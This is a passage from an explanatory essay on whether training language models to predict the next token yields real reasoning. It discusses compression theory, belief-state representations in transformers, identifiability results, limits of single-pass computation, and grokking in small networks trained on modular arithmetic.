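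His answer starts with two datasets, X and Y. X could be a huge body of unlabelled text, and Y the data for a task someone cares about. One can compress them separately or join them first. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y, so the joint compressed file should be no longer than the two separate ones combined. Any reduction in length measures the structure that X and Y share.

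If X is 5,000 sums and Y is 500 different ones, then under the lengths assumed above, describing X alone takes 16,000 bits with full addition, and describing Y alone takes about 3,700 bits with the partial rule. Describing both together takes 16,000 bits, because the addition program that describes X also gives every answer in Y. A table of X would not shorten the description of Y.

Sutskever then considered how much someone could regret their choice of algorithm. An algorithm has low regret if no other algorithm could have got much more help with Y from X. Low regret doesn't mean that X is useful. If X and Y are lists of unrelated phone numbers, X gives no help with Y, so an algorithm that gets no help from X has zero regret.

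The ideal is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X. Its regret is low because of a simulation argument. If somebody has a better compressor C, a program can include C and run it, so that

K(X) ≤ (length of X compressed by C) + (length of C) + a constant

Today's networks can't read a whole training set as input while answering a question, which makes K(Y|X) an awkward target. Sutskever got round this with a standard result:

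K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + a small logarithmic term

Compressing X and Y together is therefore about as good as compressing Y with access to X. In practice, this means combining both datasets into one training set and minimising the total loss.

The last step goes from ideal compressors to real networks. A network with many layers can carry out small programs, so Sutskever described gradient descent as a search over programs that run with limited memory and a limited number of steps. He suggested that larger networks come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor.

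He admitted that this involved a lot of hand-waving, and that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without it, as learning which text tends to follow which. For more direct support, he cited OpenAI's 2020 iGPT experiment, in which transformers learned to predict the next pixel. As their predictions improved, simple probes identified what was in the picture more accurately. But he said the theory doesn't explain why such simple probes should work.

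K(Y|X) is the length of a program, and its definition places no conditions on the program's intermediate results. The talk gives a good reason to expect that an ideal compressor of text would pick up whatever rules the text shares with a later task, but, like the detective novel example, it doesn't show what training finds. In his slides, Li rejects equating compression with general intelligence. He thinks compression covers inductive inference, the discovery of regularities in data already collected, but not mathematical and logical reasoning or exploration of the physical world.

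### What training charges for

Pretraining differs most obviously from the two-part code in that its loss contains only the second part. Delétang and colleagues show how large the missing part, the weights, can be. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind with 70 billion weights, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. But its weights take up 140 gigabytes, and counting them makes the compressed version 14,008% of the original size. With smaller networks, the researchers found that each dataset had a best model size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved.

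The pretraining loss does not count the bits needed to describe the model. A network with enough capacity could store the whole table of sums and get as low a loss on those sums as a network that adds. This seems to remove the reason for preferring rules over lookup.

A good reply uses another way of sending the data, called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using the network's predictions, then both train their networks on it in the same way before moving to the second. The sender doesn't send the weights, because the receiver rebuilds them. The total message length is the sum of the losses on each example, measured before the networks train on it, plus the length of a short training program. Learning still adds to the message length through the high losses on early examples.

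Suppose a network goes through the million sums once, in random order. If it only stores answers, it can't predict the answer to a new sum, so each answer takes 11 bits to encode, or 11 million bits in all. If it works out addition after 5,000 sums, the answers up to that point take at most about 55,000 bits, and the rest take almost none. Lookup therefore takes about 200 times as many bits as the rule, not counting the bits needed to describe the network's weights.

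But the reply is limited, because web text repeats itself and a network that has stored a passage benefits when it appears again. More importantly, the prequential total is a score for the whole run, and gradient descent doesn't directly minimise it. Each update lowers the loss on the examples just processed, and either storing an answer or improving a rule can do that. Developers do favour designs and settings that learn faster, so there is some indirect pressure towards a low total.

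Gradient descent doesn't search for short programs either. All networks of the same design have the same number of weights, so in that sense none is shorter than another. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post explaining Sutskever's talk, replies that some of these networks are still simpler than others. For example, a few bits of code could replace a hundred-layer transformer with every weight set to zero. The post suggests that gradient descent favours simple functions, such as smooth ones, and takes its success on new examples as a sign that it is fairly good at finding them. That is reasonable, but simplicity for a network can be quite different from shortness in a programming language. Li points out that some very short programs are hard to learn from examples, such as one that decides whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s (the XOR problem). He adds that transformers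 cannot represent certain compositions of functions.

A network may also store neither the rule nor the answer if it can copy what it needs from the prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, prove that giving a predictor more context never raises the minimum information its weights need for a given accuracy. They then trained models of up to 750 million weights on books, varying only how much text each model could use at once. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked with windows of around 2,048 tokens and fell with longer ones. In small synthetic experiments, longer prompts made models rely on worked examples for some tasks but not others. The researchers attribute the difference to whether copying was the less complex solution, though they measured complexity only indirectly, by the average size of the training updates.

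### When the shortest program is too slow

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that tries every possibility may be very short and take longer than the age of the universe, whereas a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. Finzi and colleagues try to correct this with a measure they call epiplexity. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimises

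|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part code again, averaged over possible datasets X. The length of P* is the epiplexity, which is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever looks random to that observer. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has a very short description, but it is nearly all entropy to an observer without the key.

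The researchers demonstrated the difference with cellular automata. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps, and the new value of a cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules can be written in 8 bits. The researchers trained transformers to predict the row after 48 steps. The loss fell quickly under rule 15, which is periodic and leaves almost nothing to learn, and did not fall under rule 30, whose output looks random. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly for a long time and the estimated epiplexity was high, which means there was a lot to learn even though the rule is no longer than the other two.

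In a further test with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others first wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models compressed better. Above a certain threshold, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, giving a much shorter description. The researchers think these models had probably learned the 8-bit rule and applied it repeatedly, while the direct models had learned a growing collection of facts about moving patterns and their collisions. They infer this from the losses and description lengths and did not examine the networks' internal steps.

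If they are right, it weakens the simple argument that compression leads to the general rule. For a network that must answer in one pass, a large collection of partial rules can be the best description it can run. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic might then be a sensible solution for a fixed number of layers rather than a sign that training failed.

Finzi and colleagues also came closest to testing Sutskever's detective novel example. They quote an earlier version of it and point out that the novelist doesn't need to solve the crime, because he or she probably chose the murderer first. To imitate this, they took a random row of 32 cells, hid some of them, and trained a model to predict the full row's state after four steps of rule 30. A good predictor has to infer the hidden cells, which the program that generates the data never needs to do. With h cells hidden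 there are 2ʰ possibilities, so the lowest achievable loss is h bits, and the models reached it. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if a model tested every possibility and ruled out those that didn't fit.

A second experiment used sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The model received some of these probabilities and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. It learned to use the given probabilities first and to estimate the missing ones later, and its final loss matched the lowest possible with both strategies combined.

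These are good examples of prediction rewarding inference that the source of the data never carried out, and of gradient descent learning to do that inference. They support Sutskever's third premise and, for small tasks, his fourth. But the evidence comes only from the loss, not from interventions on the activations, and every training sequence required the same inference, which isn't true of ordinary text.

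Epiplexity doesn't separate rules from stored facts either. If the same phone numbers keep recurring in the data, the best program contains the directory, whose length then counts as structure. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the easier of the two ways to estimate epiplexity, from the area between the loss curve and its final value, is only approximate. Later researchers have begun to use the idea in training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses Zhang and Levin's approximation, which a network can optimise directly.

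### Compression and test scores

The theory doesn't settle what models learn in training, so researchers have looked for a link between compression and ability in actual models. Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained mainly on text could compress other kinds of data. They took a gigabyte each of greyscale image patches and recorded speech and cut it into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, not counting the size of the model's weights. (These figures are from the paper's main results; its abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) The best results for PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, were 58.5% and 30.3%. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large.

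Chinchilla is very unlikely to have stored these images, so it must have picked up their patterns from the earlier bytes of each piece. This is evidence of a general ability to adapt to new data, which a lookup table of text wouldn't provide. But many patterns in images are simple, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and using them doesn't require anything like a chain of reasoning.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public language models needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers, all chosen to be newer than the models' training data. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks, using base models only. Models that compressed better scored higher. Across the three areas, the correlation between average bits per character and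 average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points.

The relationship depended on matching the compressed text to the subject of the test. Compression of general web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than compression of mathematics papers did. The researchers left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. These models scored higher than their compression predicted and gave unusually high probabilities to the text of the benchmarks, which suggested that they had been trained on it.

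In a follow-up on programming, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation between compression and scores when they tested newer code models on the earlier coding tests. They then built a broader set of tests covering several languages and tasks, briefly trained every model further so that formatting errors wouldn't distort the scores, and measured compression on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The relationship was now strong but logarithmic rather than linear, with a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. They suggest that the earlier line was one end of this curve. Compression therefore still correlates with coding scores in newer models, but the shape of the relationship depends on the tests and how researchers run them.

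Neither study can show how the models get their answers. Larger models with more training data can store more facts and may also learn better procedures, and either change would improve both compression and scores. Huang and colleagues found that compression correlated about as strongly with scores on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz (−0.951), as with scores on mathematical reasoning as a whole (around −0.95), so these correlations can't separate recall from reasoning.

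Even a perfect match in loss would leave the question open. Finzi and colleagues point out that models trained on different data can reach the same loss but differ greatly in how well they do on new tasks. In the example of the million sums, a model that has stored nine-tenths of the answers and gives every possible answer equal probability on the rest has an average loss of about 1.1 bits. A model that works out every sum by a general procedure but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.47 has about the same loss.

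## What an accurate predictor must represent

A low loss alone could show that a network contains something every accurate predictor must have, even though it doesn't show whether the network adds by a rule or looks up answers. One candidate is the information an ideal observer should retain from the past at each point in a sequence, which the theory of optimal prediction defines exactly.

### Two coins

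Suppose someone has two coins. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. They pick one at random and flip it repeatedly, and after each flip they swap it for the other with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the results and has to predict the next flip.

Before the first flip, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.50. If the flip lands heads, the probability that it used the first coin rises to 0.9. A swap may follow, so the probability that the next flip uses the first coin is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the forecast of heads is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. A second head raises the probability that the next flip uses the first coin to 0.881 and the forecast of heads to 0.805. The forecast never rises above about 0.811, however long the run of heads, because a swap may have just happened.

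The observer's probabilities for the two coins, such as 0.82 and 0.18, are a belief state. In general, a belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of a process after seeing its output so far. It contains all the information in the past output that helps predict future output. A count of heads doesn't, because the order of the flips also matters. Heads followed by tails gives a forecast of 0.395, while tails followed by heads gives 0.605.

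But a predictor can do nearly as well without tracking the full belief state. The best forecast from the latest flip alone has an average loss of 0.802 bits. Using the last two flips lowers this to 0.775, using three lowers it to 0.768, and each further flip helps less. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If old evidence about the hidden state fades, the error from using only a window of recent tokens shrinks exponentially as the window grows. A low loss on such a process is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks the full belief state, and finding out whether it does requires examining the network's internals.

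### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with small transformers. They quote Sutskever's remark to Patel about next-token prediction and call the intuition natural but not formal. Their formal version uses hidden Markov models, processes that emit a token and move between hidden states at each step. If η is the current belief state and x is the token that arrives, the new belief state is

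η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of probabilities, one for each way of emitting x and moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the coins, the table for heads has 0.81 and 0.09 in its first row and 0.01 and 0.09 in its second. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), multiplying by this table gives (0.41, 0.09), and dividing by their sum gives (0.82, 0.18), as before.

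The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the output of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The training data did not include the hidden states. For every possible input, they recorded the 64 activations at each position in the final layer, calculated the ideal belief state, and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal there, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression recovered this fractal from the activations with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so it was not just an artifact of the regression.

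With Mess3, as with the coins, the ideal forecast determines the belief state, so a network that represents only its forecast would still pass the test. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both, so different belief states can lead to the same forecast for the next bit.

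The network still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). For distances between the ideal next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. No single layer contained the whole pattern, which appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all four.

These results show that training a network to predict one token at a time can produce representations with information about later tokens. But they don't settle two of the three tests for a reasoning-like representation. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they didn't show that the network uses the belief states. And in one check they held back 80% of the inputs from the regression, but not from the network. With three tokens and a window of ten, there are 59,049 full-length sequences, and training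 drew at least 64 million, so the network saw each one about a thousand times on average. It could have learned the update rule or stored a belief state for each sequence.

### Larger models and more natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, addressed both problems. They prompted six open language models, from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so these were unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states from later activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of process and language model.

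The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output moved towards the forecast implied by the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

This comes close to passing all three tests, in models that nobody had trained on these processes. The main doubt is whether the belief state itself causes the effect. It includes the next forecast, so changing it can also change the forecast, which might produce the effect alone. The researchers also moved the belief state in directions that leave the next forecast unchanged. This changed what probes could read in later layers, but the researchers say it is unresolved whether the extra information affects predictions of later tokens. They had also chosen processes that the models predicted well, so we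 can't infer from the results how common such representations are.

Sequences of two or three letters are also very different from prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a hidden variable into ordinary-looking text. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each new token had a 5% chance of a move to a neighbouring direction. He then trained a transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

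A probe on this network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Chance is 12.5%, and an ideal observer who knew how the text was made would score 76.2%. The fit to the ideal belief state was partial (R² = 0.49), and most of it came from recognising the traces of each direction in recent words. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the others, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents without learning the ring. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to the first network's knowledge of how the direction changes, but he didn't test whether the network uses the belief state.

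The evidence is weakest for hidden variables that researchers did not deliberately put into the training data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained language models for groups of features arranged like belief states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

Natural text also has far too many hidden variables for a network to store a probability for every combination. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, but twenty probabilities, one for each variable, are enough to describe them. According to Jerpelea, *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, a 2026 follow-up by Shai's group, found that small transformers similarly keep a belief state for each factor in its own nearly separate part of the activations.

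### Looking back instead of remembering

None of these experiments shows that a low loss requires belief states. A proof exists for recurrent networks, such as the LSTM that learned the sentiment of reviews. A recurrent network keeps only a running summary of the past, so it can't recover a discarded detail that matters ten tokens later. An ideal recurrent predictor must therefore keep everything relevant to predicting future tokens. Shai and colleagues say that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.

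A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it can predict optimally without its final activations at every position being a belief state. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives an example with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so the network's final activations after the first letter can be identical for A and B, and it still predicts C with certainty. At the C, the network uses attention to retrieve the first letter and predicts the last one. Its loss is the lowest possible, 1 bit for the first letter and nothing for the others, even though its final activations after the first letter don't distinguish the two possible endings.

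With a filler letter, as in ACCA and BCCB, an ideal observer at the first C knows how the sequence will end. The network doesn't need to represent the first letter in any layer at that position, because it can still predict the ending correctly when it reaches the second C.

Trained networks do seem to leave information out. On a small path-finding puzzle, the same paper trained probes to read future steps from a network's state. The state held only partial information about those steps when the network was trained only to predict the next token, but complete information when the network also learned to predict backwards from the end.

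Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, try to close the gap by adding a second training task. A small extra network must predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that a transformer which does both tasks perfectly must have belief states in its final layer, because its current activations would be enough to generate the rest of the sequence. They report better results than ordinary training on reasoning and planning tasks. If ordinary training reliably produced compact belief states, we would expect the second task to help less.

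A lookup table is a counterexample here too. A table with 2,047 entries could list the right forecast for every sequence of up to ten coin flips, including the forecast before any flips, and would match the update rule's loss exactly on those sequences. Theorems that draw conclusions from the loss have to rule out such cases with assumptions about the network, the data or both.

### When a representation follows from the predictions

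Identifiability theorems say when observed data determine hidden causes, apart from harmless differences such as a change of scale. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove one for next-token prediction. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited set of values, generate both a context x and the next token. For example, one concept might be the topic and another the tone. The model turns the context into a list of numbers f(x) in its final layer, and compares this list with one for each token to calculate the probabilities. Under their conditions,

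f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁|x), log p(c₂|x), …] + b

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible combinations of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. So the final layer contains a linear mixture of the logarithms of the probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each combination. This would help to explain why simple linear probes can find concepts such as sentiment.

The theorem assumes that the model predicts the true probabilities and that its token vectors are varied enough. The context and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must also differ very little in what they imply about the concepts, with or without the context. The researchers consider these conditions mild, but near certainty about the concepts is a demanding requirement for real text, which often leaves a writer's intention open.

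Even when the conditions hold, the formula computes activations from the probabilities of different combinations of concepts, and it may be impossible to recover those probabilities from the activations. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while the final layer of a typical open model has a few thousand numbers, so many different sets of probabilities can give the same activations.

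The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, which matters more for the question of reasoning. It assumes that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. For "226 − 68 =", the concepts must therefore determine the answer, and the theorem implies that the final layer encodes it, which we already knew from the model's output. It doesn't show whether any layer computed a borrow.

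The requirement to match the true probabilities also has to be met exactly, because a model can predict almost perfectly without coming close to the representation that perfect prediction would determine. Suppose two models agree on everything except one rare token, to which the first correctly gives a probability of one in a million and the second gives one in a million million. The mistake adds only about 0.00002 bits to the second model's loss. But the final layer has to reproduce the logarithms of the probabilities, and these two logarithms are about as far apart as those of 0.9 and one in a million. The models can therefore have almost identical losses and very different final-layer activations.

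### Do different models converge?

Trained models might arrive at a shared representation even if theory can't guarantee one. Huh and colleagues proposed this as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They observed that image and language models represent data more similarly as the models grow, and suggested that both converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by giving matching representations to two views of the same thing. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that JEPAs trained separately on pictures and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their pairs of views relate the same states of the world. The proof assumes a unique best solution and an idealised world with a finite number of states.

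One analysis treats next-token prediction as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with poor pairs of views. The two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share the writer's vocabulary and style as well as the subject. Because style helps predict the next word, the network devotes part of its representation to style, and that part has no counterpart in images.

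The alignment score is the percentage of an item's ten nearest neighbours that an image model and a text model share, measured across 1,024 pictures with matching texts. Chance would give about 1%. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the language models tested, reached 15.4%. A text JEPA with 109 million weights, trained on text from 940 million web images, reached 18.4%. On the same collection of text, next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many training samples as the JEPA to reach similar alignment.

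Both researchers favour JEPAs, and a test based on captions suits a network trained on descriptions of pictures. Still, convergence between language and image models seems real but limited, since even a model with 72 billion weights shares fewer than two of ten neighbours with the image model. Some agreement is evidence that prediction tends to pick up structure in the world. It is much weaker evidence of reasoning, because two models can represent a beach and a harbour as similar without either carrying out a chain of steps.

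### What one pass cannot compute

The arguments so far assume that a network can calculate whatever the best prediction requires, but a single pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 32 layers. It can do many calculations in parallel, but any sequence of steps that depend on one another must fit within those 32 layers. Work at earlier positions doesn't raise this limit, because attention in layer 20 can't use what layer 25 computed for an earlier token.

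Some long calculations can be done in a few rounds. Suppose a text describes 4,096 swaps among five cups and then says which cup holds the ball. A person would follow the swaps one by one, but a network could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds. Other calculations have no known shortcut. A text might give the first row of a cellular automaton and then its row after 10,000 steps. The first row fully determines the later row, but for some rules nobody knows a way to find it that is much faster than running the steps. Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors is a similar case.

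Merrill and Sabharwal formalised this limit in 2023. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result: in a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can compute. If it can write down intermediate results, it can in principle run any program. The claim that some problems can't be solved in a single pass depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

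Updating a belief state one token at a time also takes a long chain of steps. Small transformers seem to approximate these updates. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), their intermediate activations match a formula in which attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, without working through the tokens in order.

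Gaitonde and colleagues studied how much written notes can help, using an artificial language with a hidden tree. The top of the tree has a random colour, and each branch below it has a random colour different from its parent's. The text lists only the colours at the bottom. One experiment used three colours and a tree with six levels below the top and four branches at each branch point, so each text was 4,096 colours long. A text is valid if some correctly coloured tree could have produced it.

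A proof shows that if each point has enough branches for the number of colours, a model that sees only a limited stretch of recent text will almost certainly produce an invalid colouring. Each part can look fine by itself, but the parts don't fit together, like functions that each compile but fail to compile as one program. To avoid such failures, the stretch the model sees has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

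A model with a small working memory can instead generate the language exactly, because each colour depends on the rest of the tree only through the chain of branches above it. In the experiment that chain has six colours, so notes on those colours and the current place in the tree are enough. The required memory grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Transformers trained with such notes matched the true language with context windows far shorter than the text, while those trained without them failed unless the window covered nearly all of it.

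The limit here comes from the length of the window, not the number of layers, and the researchers call the benefit of the notes "statistical rather than computational". The notes preserve information that the model would otherwise lose. The researchers added them to the training sequences, so the successful models learned to predict the hidden colours as ordinary tokens. This matters for Sutskever's third premise because most text doesn't include its writer's intermediate steps, and a model trained on it has to infer them within its layers or predict without them.

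## Small models that can either learn a rule or memorise answers

The fourth premise of Sutskever's argument is about what training does when a rule and a set of stored answers would both fit the data. It is hard to tell which one a model has used on ordinary text. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial tasks with known rules, leaving out some examples, and then examine how the networks handle those examples.

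### Fitting random labels

Gradient descent can fit labels that follow no rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then trained the same networks with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. One network with about 1.65 million weights matched every training label in both cases. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. Random labels lengthened training only by a small factor. A larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

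So a network can fit its training data without finding any structure. This weakens Sutskever's argument less than it may seem to, because it is about loss on fresh text, where a network that has only memorised does badly. But it rules out the explanation that networks find patterns because they have no room to memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that deep networks are not a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data.

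Zhang and colleagues also tested weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss. Without it, accuracy on new images fell only from 86.03% to 85.75%. Most of the networks could still memorise random labels with weight decay switched on. The penalty therefore wasn't the main reason the same network found patterns in the true labels.

### A late jump in accuracy

Arithmetic, unlike photographs, has an exact rule to compare a network with. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The paper trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on part of a table of answers and tested it on the rest. The transformer received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate to one another only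 from the table.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table's 9,312 entries for training. The network was nearly perfect on those entries within 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at around a million. The researchers called this grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. If the run had been stopped at 10,000 steps, the network would have appeared only to memorise.

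The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalise for each 1% of data removed. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training examples and on unseen ones tended to rise together. Networks failed to find some rules in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise even when it trained on 95% of the table.

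### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. If a is at angle wa, adding b means turning by a further wb, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping round. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

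cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

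The position of a + b on each circle is an intermediate result, though the method is nothing like column addition, and it does well on all three tests for a reasoning-like representation. The researchers could read its sine and cosine from the MLP's activations. When they removed the ten directions that carry these values, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell to half its original value. The procedure also worked on the 70% of pairs the network had not seen. However, the network had seen every individual number in other pairs, and the task doesn't include longer numbers that would allow a harder test.

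Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its development. At each stage of training they removed the five circles from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised without using the circles. It then relied on them more and more until about epoch 9,400, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. It shed the memorised answers only after that, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The rule had therefore formed well before the jump, but testing the network's answers at epoch 9,000 would not have revealed it.

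Changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for modular addition, according to earlier research described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the growth of such circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features an advantage over others.

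### Why the rule can replace memorised answers

Once a network answers every training example correctly, further training might seem to have nothing left to improve. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it can still make the answers cheaper. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = cross-entropy loss + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. More confident right answers lower the first term, but usually take larger weights, which raise the second. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation, and the researchers call it efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. When a memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit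 and weakening the other.

A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example. A general circuit already covers the new examples, so its weights don't need to grow. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it the general circuit is more efficient. This is like comparing a table of sums with an addition program, but measuring the size of the weights instead of the number of bits. It also adds a penalty for the model's own size, which plain next-token loss lacks. Grokking also requires the network to learn the memorising circuit faster than the general one. Otherwise the network would use the general circuit from the start, and there would be no delay before it generalised.

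The researchers measured separately how large the weights had to be for memorising and for the general circuit. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much of the addition table that they relied almost entirely on the general circuit. For equally confident answers, memorising needed larger weights when there were more random answers to store, but the general circuit's weights didn't have to grow with the dataset. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in extreme cases memorising was more efficient than the general circuit.

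The theory's best support comes from a prediction about a network that has already learned the rule. The researchers trained a network on the whole table, then continued training it on a small part. Nothing in the smaller set contradicts the rule, but if the set is below the critical size, memorising it takes smaller weights than keeping the rule. As predicted, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero, which the researchers call ungrokking. The fall was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory also allowed for networks that reach only partial accuracy on the rest of the table, when the two circuits need weights of about the same size. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended that way.

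Ungrokking is evidence against a strong reading of "forces". The network already had a general procedure that fitted every remaining example, yet further training replaced it with memorised answers. Training on enough different examples prevented this.

It is less clear how much of this depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. In Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods, but their best-known run grokked without it. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits.

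Their explanation also assumes that no circuits lie between the memorising ones and the general ones. That is doubtful for language models, because the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B lie in between. With many such heuristics available, more data might move a model from one to a better one without ever producing a sudden jump or a complete rule.

### Model size and speed

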